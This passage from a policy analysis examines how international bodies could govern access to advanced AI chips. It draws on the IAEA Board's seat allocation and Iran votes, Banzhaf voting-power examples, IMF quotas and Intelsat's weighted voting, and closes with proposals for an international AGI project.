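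- The group on principles collected members' proposals in a catalogue and condensed them into a single draft. In April 1982 the whole committee went through it principle by principle and found wording for several disputed points that most could accept, on condition that they agreed on the document as a whole.
- The group on emergency and back-up mechanisms worked on what should happen if a buyer's supplies failed. Yugoslavia submitted a sketch of one mechanism, the IAEA's staff described four more, and the committee took the Yugoslav paper as the basis for further work.

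The committee also planned to discuss how states could revise existing supply agreements. It reported "good prospects" for a consensus document on principles, and its officers suggested finishing a report by spring 1983, in time for the UN conference.

The committee never produced the principles. The conference was delayed until 1987 and also closed without agreeing on any, and the committee suspended its work the same year. An expert group that the IAEA convened in 2004 reviewed this and similar schemes and found several causes of failure, mainly that states could not agree on which non-proliferation commitments should entitle a country to take part. Under the consensus rule, that disagreement blocked any agreement, because a compromise on one principle had no effect until everyone accepted the rest.

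The market had also made the question less urgent. Reactor orders fell, uranium became plentiful and cheap, and suppliers competed for customers who had feared being cut off. Chip importers cannot count on the same relief while one country's rules apply to practically every advanced chip. The idea of a back-up supply survived, and in 2019 the IAEA took delivery of fuel for a reserve in Kazakhstan. Voluntary contributions paid for the reserve, which holds enough for roughly one large reactor core. Members can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons.

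### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

Since 2021 China has taken the importing states' case to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted further resolutions under the same title in December 2022, 2024 and 2026.

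The UN General Assembly's 2024 text goes well beyond the treaties. It recognises the "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The NPT applies the word "inalienable" to a party's right to develop nuclear energy. It promises the right to take part in exchange separately, only to parties and only in the nuclear field. The Assembly combined the two rights and dropped both limits, so its wording could cover graphics processors.

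The Assembly also noted "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements, and said such arrangements should be transparent and inclusive. It urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, wording close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's wording has force because its parties have obligations about chemicals, but states have hardly any obligations about chips that a restriction could breach.

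China applied the latest resolution to AI. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on the vote of 4 December, Beijing time. He mentioned AI and the widening technology gap between North and South, and condemned the abuse of export controls as a technological "iron curtain". He said that the resolution had again won a high vote, though the report gives no count. In 2021 the supporters made up about 40 per cent of the Assembly's 193 members. China's support for unrestricted trade is also awkward, because it has required licences for exports of several rare-earth metals since 2025.

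None of the five countries on the US list of November 2026 sponsored the 2021 text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) or the UN General Assembly's 2024 draft. Sponsoring a text signals more support than voting for it, so this doesn't show that they disagree. Singapore or Brazil may see more to gain from a quiet bargain with Washington than from a Chinese text.

A Russian resolution has divided states in a similar way. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the drafters called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly of a few companies and states. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), which relies largely on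 the Russian delegation's account, reports that Western states objected most to the passages on sharing technology and assisting development. A Chinese resolution of July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity had 140 supporters, according to Vedomosti. Some of the difference must be due to hostility to Russia, but governments also find it easier to endorse help in general than to criticise a particular supplier's restrictions.

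### What a clause on compute would have to settle

No treaty promises access to compute. In his essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar relies instead on the sovereign equality of states and on the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. The declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. World trade law limits export restrictions but makes an exception for national security. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, which covers electronics, rests only on political commitments, so suppliers cannot argue that a treaty obliges them to control chips.

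A promise of access would have to say whether it covers holding chips, renting time on someone else's, or both, since the November rule restricts both. It would also have to say which uses it covers. The three weapons treaties allow peaceful uses, and nuclear inspectors can check for some forbidden ones by weighing uranium. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre learns where they are, but little about whether they are running a weather forecast or designing a weapon.

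Membership is an even harder problem. The United States would not sign a treaty that let China join and claim the right of access. If the founders excluded China, the treaty would become another club, though its members would have better access.

Importing states would also need something to give in return. Under the NPT, non-nuclear-weapon states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but Malaysia has no comparable AI weapon to renounce. It can offer enforcement, at some cost to itself, by registering chips, checking resales at customs, inspecting data centres and prosecuting smugglers. Suppliers might also ask for safety rules on AI development, but those have less to do with diversion.

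The following two sentences are one possible clause:

> A supplier party shall not restrict exports of advanced AI chips to another party that registers the chips, inspects the data centres that hold them and acts against diversion, unless it has specific evidence that the other party has neglected these duties or that a named buyer is diverting chips. Before restricting exports to a party as a whole, the supplier shall give that party its reasons and sixty days to answer them. During those sixty days, it may hold shipments at their recent monthly average.

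It follows the weak reading of the older clauses, since a government can promise to let Nvidia sell but not that Nvidia will.

In the country-listing case, officials who wanted to require licences for five countries would have to justify each listing separately and give each government the reasons in advance. The limit on shipments would deter stockpiling, but existing leaks could continue at the recent rate for two months. The supplier could still immediately cut off any buyer it had evidence against.

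A supplier could claim that requiring licences isn't a restriction under the clause, because it may still grant them. Adding "or require licences for" after "restrict" would rule out that argument, but suppliers would resist, since licence applications are one of their main ways of finding suspicious buyers. A compromise would allow licence requirements but presume approval for any party that performs its duties.

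The other weak point is that the supplier judges its own evidence, some of it secret. Malaysia might say that it had prosecuted every smuggler it caught, and Washington might reply that Malaysia had caught too few. Without an outside reviewer, Malaysia could respond only by no longer sharing its register and inspection reports, and the supplier would then know less about where the chips were.

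## Seats on a governing board: the IAEA model

If suppliers should not judge their own evidence, another body has to, and importing states will want seats on it. The usual model is the IAEA's Board of Governors, which includes both countries that sell nuclear technology and countries that only buy it.

### How the Board is filled

Thirty-five of the IAEA's 182 member states sit on its Board of Governors, and each has one vote. Under Article VI of the agency's Statute, states join the Board by designation or election.

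Filling the Board begins with designation. Each year, at least sixty days before the General Conference (the annual meeting of all members), the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten. The eight areas are North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The rule currently adds one state each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, for a total of 13. Designated members serve for a year, and the Board can designate them again without limit.

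The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, the Far East one, and South East Asia and the Pacific one. Of the two floating seats, one goes to any of the three Asian areas, and the other to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Holders of the 20 fixed seats cannot stand again for the following term. The states of each area usually agree among themselves whose turn it is. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists Brazil and Malaysia, both now on the US chip list, among the eleven states elected in September 2026.

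The IAEA Statute does not create permanent seats on the Board or make nuclear weapons a criterion for membership, although people often say that nuclear-armed states hold permanent seats. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are designated each year, but so are Canada, Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but must stand for election. In 1969 it proposed that any permanent seats should go to the nuclear-weapon states, but found little support. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board's composition drawn from the agency's archives, is the source for this and much of what follows.

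The distinction matters least to the strongest states, which have never lost a designation. In 1969 the United States described the designated members as "11 de facto permanent members". Designated seats do change hands among less powerful states. Brazil held Latin America's designated seat in 1957 and 1973, and Argentina held it in 1963. Each time, the General Conference elected whichever of the two had not been designated. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt in place of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid.

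### The bargain of 1956

The first American draft, from 1955, proposed a 16-seat board. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five to other leading producers and contributors, and only six to states elected by the whole membership. Israel commented that no other major international organisation used such a "tortuous" method to choose its governing body.

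Twelve states began meeting in Washington in February 1956 to rework the draft. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo supplied much of the West's uranium, argued that producers were entitled to seats because there would be no agency without them. Egypt replied, in effect, that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. India also proposed dividing the world into areas, and the group adopted its scheme with two names changed.

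The resulting Board had 23 members. Ten held seats as the most advanced in nuclear technology, five worldwide and five in their regions. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal shared two seats for uranium producers, one seat went to a provider of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected the remaining ten members. India had proposed the rule to restrain the industrial countries, but the rule also set India apart from its neighbours by giving it a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia.

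African and Middle Eastern states did worse. They asked the 1956 conference on the Statute to guarantee them two elected seats, but it did not. According to South Africa, the negotiators had an unwritten understanding that the area would receive a second seat anyway. Morocco stood for that seat at the first election, in 1957, and lost. African candidates fared no better in later elections, and the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". A Statute amendment in force from 1963 guaranteed the area three elected seats.

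### What the Board decides

The Board approves safeguards agreements, the contracts under which inspectors work in a country. It also approves safety standards, sends the budget to the General Conference and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. Budget decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting. Other decisions normally need a simple majority, and two-thirds of the Board must be present. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution can pass with fewer than 18 of the 35 members in favour.

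When inspectors find a breach of safeguards, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to fix the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can suspend assistance and ask for the return of material supplied through the agency.

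The Board's founders expected it to help share out nuclear supplies. Members could place material at the agency's disposal, and the Board was to consider "equitable distribution" and the needs of poorer regions before approving projects. Suppliers mostly sold directly to their customers instead, so the Board judges what countries do with nuclear material, while exporting governments decide who may buy it. A chip board with only the IAEA's powers would leave BIS free to refuse licences as it does now, unless supplier states also promised to act on the board's findings.

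### Why seats are hard to revise

The Board included 23 of about 60 members in 1957, or 38 per cent, and now includes 19 per cent. The last real enlargement took effect in 1973, when the Board grew from 25 seats to 34. The uranium producers lost their reserved seats in the same amendment, the one clear case in which states gave up a privilege written into the Statute. The amendment also added two seats for the most advanced states and ten elected seats, which probably made the loss easier to accept. Belgium, one of those producers, could still compete for a place as an advanced nuclear state.

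In 1977 five African and Asian states asked for five more elected seats on the Board, and the argument lasted 22 years. Supporters pointed out that Africa had 23 per cent of the members (25 of 109) but 15 per cent of the Board. Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, and by 1981 the United States and Canada openly opposed any enlargement. China, a powerful new member with more to offer, got a seat within months. In 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a designated seat for China, which took its place at once, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990.

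Members also could not agree on a formula for distributing seats. In 1988 a working group reported on six possible bases: number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contribution. It concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria for judging which members were "most advanced" but could not agree on how to weight them.

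In October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. It sets two conditions for entry into force:

- Two-thirds of all member states must formally accept it.
- The Board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list placing every member state in one of the eight areas.

The first condition is further from being met than it was in 2007. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reported 68 acceptances in July 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger and Senegal, which makes 70. The agency has grown to 182 members, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), which raises the requirement to 122. By the dates in the IAEA's list, the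 amendment was 49 acceptances short in August 2007, and it is now 52 short. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it. They can expect designation under either version, so they have little reason to hurry. Of the five states on the US chip list, only Brazil has accepted it.

The second condition is hard to meet because states disagree about which area Israel belongs in. Arab states would not accept an enlargement that placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, and the 90 per cent threshold helped to reassure them. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several. Twelve states still belong to no area, so they cannot be elected to the Board. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

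A self-adjusting formula would avoid some of this. In 1982 Spain proposed calculating the number of seats from the agency's total membership and designating states by their installed nuclear generating capacity, which the agency would verify. Developing countries largely ignored the idea and kept pressing for their own five seats. Chile later objected that Latin America's share would fall. Such a rule is much easier to adopt when an agency is founded, because no state has a seat to lose yet.

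### The Board's votes on Iran

A board with mixed membership is supposed to produce more convincing findings than a suppliers' club, and the IAEA Board's votes on Iran are the best test of this.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
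| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demanded information on Iran's uranium and access to its sites | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In 2005 most Non-Aligned Movement members on the IAEA board abstained from the vote finding Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but India voted in favor. In February 2006 Russia, China, Brazil and Egypt voted with India to refer Iran to the Security Council, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The breadth of that majority made it hard for Iran to dismiss it as Western. The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions in December 2006.

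India's vote is limited evidence of independent judgement because India was then negotiating a nuclear trade agreement with the United States. Days before the 2006 vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that the agreement would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. A chip supplier can put the same kind of pressure on board members that depend on it.

Russia and China have opposed all the recent resolutions. They and Niger cast the three votes against in June 2026, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*, and again in September, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Support was still broad, as at least seven of the 23 votes for the September resolution came from outside the United States, Canada, Europe excluding Russia,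 Japan, South Korea and Australia, which together can fill at most 16 seats under the present formula. But the referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The contrast with 2006 suggests that agreement among the great powers mattered more than the number of importing states in the majority.

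A board also cannot control what its members or other states do with a finding. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the board's June 2025 vote, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Most discussion of an "IAEA for AI" has been about inspection. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI projects above a threshold of capability or compute would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. They did not say which countries would govern it. They focused on developers of the most powerful systems, so a country that only buys chips would have no obvious claim to a seat on its board.

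In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole countries for meeting oversight standards. They modelled it on the bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, and suggested that states could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to countries without a certificate. This is country listing by an international body, and a change of one or two seats on its council could decide whether Malaysia's data centres get chips. In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI considered an international agency but did not recommend one for the time being.

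Neither the OpenAI post nor the general appeal to the IAEA as a model settles what counts as "most advanced", how Taiwan would take part, or how the seats would change as the industry changes.

### A chip board with the same formula

Applying the IAEA's rule to chips requires ranking countries, most obviously by their role in making advanced chips or by the compute installed on their territory. The table shows a plausible top ten under each measure, and under a mixed rule that takes five states by each. The lower places are rough guesses.

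| Criterion | Ten worldwide seats | Areas that get a regional seat | Designated seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Germany, Britain, Ireland, Israel, Singapore | Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, Middle East and South Asia | 14 |
| Installed compute | United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, India, UAE, Malaysia | Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa | 13 |
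| Five by each | United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Britain, France, Germany, India, UAE | Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, South East Asia and the Pacific | 14 |

With 22 elected members, only the compute version has exactly 35 seats, because the number of regional seats depends on which regions the top ten states are in. To fix the total at 35, drafters would have to give up an elected seat in each of the other two versions.

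Several seats depend on the criterion. Under the compute rule, the Netherlands has no seat, although ASML's machines are indispensable, and a supplier without a seat has less reason to follow the board's decisions. Under the chip-making rule, the UAE and Malaysia lose their seats, and India keeps one only as the leading state in its area. India's seat also depends on counting Israel as Western European, as in the table and one recent IAEA proposal. If Israel were counted in the Middle East and South Asia instead, that area would already have a member in the top ten, and India would have to stand for election.

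Taiwan is missing from every row, though it manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips. It is not a member of the UN or the IAEA, and China would oppose its joining as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it as a separate customs territory, which is a possible precedent, but China would probably resist a similar arrangement more strongly in a security body.

Ranking states by installed compute has two further problems. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, so small margins separate the lower-ranked countries and one large data centre could change their order. A country's compute also depends partly on the licences it gets. If the United States refused chips to Malaysia for a few years, Malaysia could lose its seat on the body that reviews such refusals. Ranking states by the compute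 they had before any restriction would prevent this.

The elected seats would also need to be redistributed, because their current allocation reflects bargains over nuclear energy rather than where data centres are. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all belong to South East Asia and the Pacific, which has one guaranteed elected seat and can compete for the two floating seats. Latin America has five guaranteed elected seats.

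### The country-listing case before the chip board

Suppose the supplier states have agreed not to list a country without the board's approval, and the United States proposes listing the five countries. Under the compute rule, Malaysia and Brazil hold designated seats, and Thailand might hold an elected one. Each of the five sees the case against it and responds before the board votes. A separate difficulty is how much secret intelligence 35 governments could safely see.

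The IAEA Statute does not bar a state from voting on its own case. The UN Charter, by contrast, requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state facing it from taking part in a decision to block it.

Such a rule would barely change how many members the United States must persuade. If all 35 members vote, approval takes 18 votes, so with Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand voting no, the United States must persuade 17 of the other 31. If those three cannot vote, approval takes 17 votes and it must persuade 16. Excluding the United States as well lowers the threshold to 16 votes, so it must still persuade 16. Since each side gives up so little, barring both the proposer and the accused is worth doing to build trust in the result.

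The rule should apply to one country at a time. If the board voted on all five together, a supplier could add countries to the proposal to take away their votes. Separate votes would also force the board to look at the evidence on each country. They would let Malaysia and Thailand trade votes on each other's cases, but keeping ballots sealed until after the last vote would make such trades harder to enforce.

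The listed states might still be outvoted. Western governments passed every resolution in the table on Iran, largely because members who disliked a resolution abstained. Importing states may be less inclined to abstain on chips, since any of them could be listed next. But the United States would have little reason to join a board on which it expected to be outvoted. A more likely bargain would let a supplier override the board after publishing its reasons, giving the five states a hearing and a public verdict but no control over the outcome.

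The Board is much too slow for the diversion case. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and took fifteen months to report the finding to the Security Council. A chip board could review a decision to cut off a suspect data centre afterwards, but somebody else would have to make that decision.

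## Votes weighted by contribution

The United States would have little reason to join a chip board on which it had one vote in 35. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually in proportion to how much money they contribute or how much they use a shared service. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has used weighted voting since the 1940s. Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, used it from 1964.

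### Why vote share differs from power

If three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs 51, any two of them can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the holder of 2 votes has as much power as either of the others.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf found the reverse problem on a county board in New York State in 1965. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a majority required 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, but one of them and all three smaller members together had at most 56 votes. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change a result.

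The index named after him counts how often a member's votes matter. A coalition here means any group of members who vote yes. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition wins with that member's votes and loses without them. The Banzhaf index is the member's share of all such cases:

power of a member = (coalitions to which the member is critical) ÷ (the same count added up over all members)

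Suppose a chip regime has five members and 100 votes. The lead supplier has 45 votes, two other suppliers have 15 and 10, and two importers have 20 and 10. The four members other than the lead supplier can vote yes or no in 16 combinations.

At a threshold of 51, the lead supplier needs six more votes, which any other member can provide. It is critical in 14 of the 16 combinations of the other four members' votes. The exceptions are when all four vote no, because the proposal fails anyway, and when all four vote yes, because their 55 votes are enough without it. Each of the four is critical twice, once when the lead supplier is the only other member voting yes and once when the other three all vote yes without the lead supplier. That makes 14 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22 critical cases.

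At a threshold of 70, the lead supplier needs 25 more votes. Ten combinations of the other members provide them, and those members cannot pass anything without the lead supplier. The importer with 20 votes is critical in four cases, when the lead supplier's only other support comes from the supplier with 15, either member with 10, or both members with 10. The importer with 10 votes is critical in only two, when that support comes from the supplier with 15 or the importer with 20.

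| Member | Votes | Critical cases at 51 | Power at 51 | Critical cases at 70 | Power at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead supplier | 45 | 14 | 64% | 10 | 45% |
| Second supplier | 15 | 2 | 9% | 4 | 18% |
| Third supplier | 10 | 2 | 9% | 2 | 9% |
| Larger importer | 20 | 2 | 9% | 4 | 18% |
| Smaller importer | 10 | 2 | 9% | 2 | 9% |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 100% | 22 | 100% |

With a threshold of 51, the larger importer's ten extra votes give it no additional voting power. Raising the threshold to 70 doubles the importer's voting power and reduces the lead supplier's share, but also gives the lead supplier a veto.

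A higher threshold also makes it harder to pass any proposal. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 ways, of which 16 pass a proposal at a threshold of 51 and 10 at a threshold of 70. Whether that helps importers depends on the proposal. In the country-listing case, a threshold of 70 makes it harder to list the five states. But if taking Malaysia off the list also needs 70 votes, the lead supplier can keep it there indefinitely.

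The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true. The three suppliers in the example have 70 votes between them, so if they always vote together, the importers have no power at either threshold. If the threshold were 71, the suppliers would need the votes of one importer, and either importer's would be enough. An importing state negotiating its place in such a regime should therefore worry less about its own percentage of the votes than about whether the suppliers can reach the threshold without any importer.

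### The IMF

Each IMF member has a quota, counted in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account. The IMF's Diriyah Guiding Principles (2026) state that a member's quota determines how much it must pay in, guides how much it can borrow, sets its share of any new SDRs and, together with "basic votes", determines its voting power. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

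Ethiopia has an IMF quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase* (2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes, which raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06 per cent of quotas to 0.09 per cent of votes. Basic votes made up about 11 per cent of the total when the IMF began, but their number stayed fixed while quotas grew, and by the 2000s they were down to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 set them at a constant 5.5 per cent. To protect small importers this way, a chip regime would have to set basic votes at a fixed percentage of the total from the start.

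The Fund also has a formula for what quotas ought to be:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly favours smaller economies, and the Fund then rescales the results so they add up to 100. Members treat the outcome as a guide and negotiate the actual quotas.

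The United States has about 17.4 per cent of quotas and 16.5 per cent of votes in the IMF. Major changes need 85 per cent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 per cent can block them, and only the United States has that many. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calls this an effective veto. The veto survived a long fall in the US share because members raised the threshold. In the 1970s, as that share approached 20 per cent, they increased the majority needed to amend the IMF's founding articles from 80 to 85 per cent.

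#### Waiting for Congress

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and move more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. The US government had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The deal took effect in January 2016.

In December 2023 the governors approved the next increase, which raised every member's quota by 50 per cent, a total of SDR 238.6 billion or about $320 billion, according to the IMF (2023). Because all quotas rose in the same proportion, each member's share stayed the same, which avoided the argument over shares.

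Even so, members have been slow to consent. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas have accepted it in writing. By the end of October 2024, members with 36.65 per cent had done so, the IMF reported. A year later, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had accepted, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them. All the other members together hold only about 82.6 per cent, so the increase cannot take effect without US consent.

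The Fund's Executive Board has kept extending the deadline for consent to quota increases by six months at a time. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that a decision of 8 May 2026 moved it to 15 November. In mid-October the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). Two days later, at a meeting in Bangkok, the ministers who steer the Fund called for faster progress, PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026) reports. The Fund can wait because most of its lenders have extended temporary loans to it. A chip regime would have no such stopgap if a delayed vote left a country's data centres without processors.

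Plans to change the shares have moved even more slowly. In late 2024 the ministers promised to develop "possible approaches" to realignment by June 2025. By April 2025 they had postponed this to spring 2026 and were promising only a set of principles, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. In April 2026 the chair of the ministers' committee endorsed these Diriyah principles as a guide to the next quota review, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). IANS reports that the United States wants any realignment to be based on a new formula, which members would first have to agree on.

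#### Why founding shares resist change

One member's share can rise only if another's falls, and the members that would lose share also vote on the change. China has 6.40 per cent of IMF quotas and Japan 6.47, although China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's. Brazil has pressed for a redistribution, but stronger members do not want to give way, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report that uses the Japanese and Chinese shares as its example.

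A high threshold makes this worse. Founders usually choose one to protect the minority, but it also protects a member whose share has become too large. Because a quota also sets what a member pays and guides what it can borrow, a country cannot bargain about votes alone. Chip negotiators would do better to keep votes separate from entitlements to chips, or every dispute about representation will also be a dispute about supplies.

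### Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It led in the technology, and its national satellite company, COMSAT, had already ordered the first satellite. But it wanted a system that would win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could get. This account comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

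The interim agreements, which the founders signed in 1964, based votes on use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. International calls counted, and so did domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which brought in traffic to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico and raised the US total. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could have no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. The US share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (The figures do not quite fit, since taking 17 per cent off 60.1 leaves 49.9. An opening share of 61 per cent would fit better.)

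The United States had a guaranteed majority, so it could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent together, so the United States needed at least some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days on satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could meet without Europe.

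The Banzhaf index shows how much those 60 days mattered, if we assume that the Europeans voted as one bloc, as they had negotiated, and that Canada, Japan and Australia voted as another. Under the 12.5 per cent rule, the United States and Europe each had half the voting power, and the other three had none because their votes could not change the result. Under the 8.5 per cent rule, the United States had 60 per cent, Europe had 20 per cent and the other three together had 20 per cent. Europe lost its veto because the United States could now win a vote with the support of either bloc.

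In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The rules probably still mattered, since European negotiators knew what would happen if a dispute ran past the deadline. A similar deadline would suit the country-listing case. Importers could delay a listing for up to sixty days while they answered the evidence.

The interim agreements also obliged the United States to call a conference, open to every member, to negotiate permanent ones. This was largely a concession to the Europeans. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms temporarily in return for a chance to negotiate better ones later. Talks began in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. They capped the US share at 40 per cent, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

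So the United States gave up the kind of dominance at Intelsat that it has kept at the IMF. The built-in renegotiation and the timing both made that possible. By 1973 the network covered the world, and the United States had already won its main argument, over which type of satellite to use. Chip controls have no point at which the big decisions are over, because new chips arrive every year or two and each raises the question of where to draw the line.

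### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests copying the model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can. It describes a joint project and includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make China more likely to join later.

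Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

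The proposal is about building AI systems, but it would also determine who gets chips. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, and countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision. It is similar to deciding whether to list a country, but the penalty is heavier.

The vote shares give importers little protection. The nine founders hold 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so together they can strike a country off without any outside votes. If one founder with an average share disagrees, the rest hold about 65 per cent and need outside votes. At first, the United States might not even need the other founders' votes, because if unsold shares carry no votes, its 52 points out of the first 77 come to 67.5 per cent. The only restraint would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which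 the draft treaty text leaves out.

Malaysia's free share, combining the portions allocated equally and by population, would be about 0.05 per cent. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so Malaysia would have to buy a larger share to get one.

Forethought itself raises several objections. It calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but accepts this in order to get any international control at all. It worries that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than a national one and could fall behind competitors, that secrets would be harder to keep among more governments, and that centralising AI development could concentrate power and lead to its abuse. AI also matters more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes the United States less likely to share it.

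Forethought also notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because TSMC and ASML have no substitutes. That strengthens the Netherlands' bargaining position, but not Thailand's or Brazil's. Importers' nearest equivalent to the ground stations is their data-centre sites and customs officers. But data centres can be built elsewhere, whereas a satellite network could not serve a country it left out.

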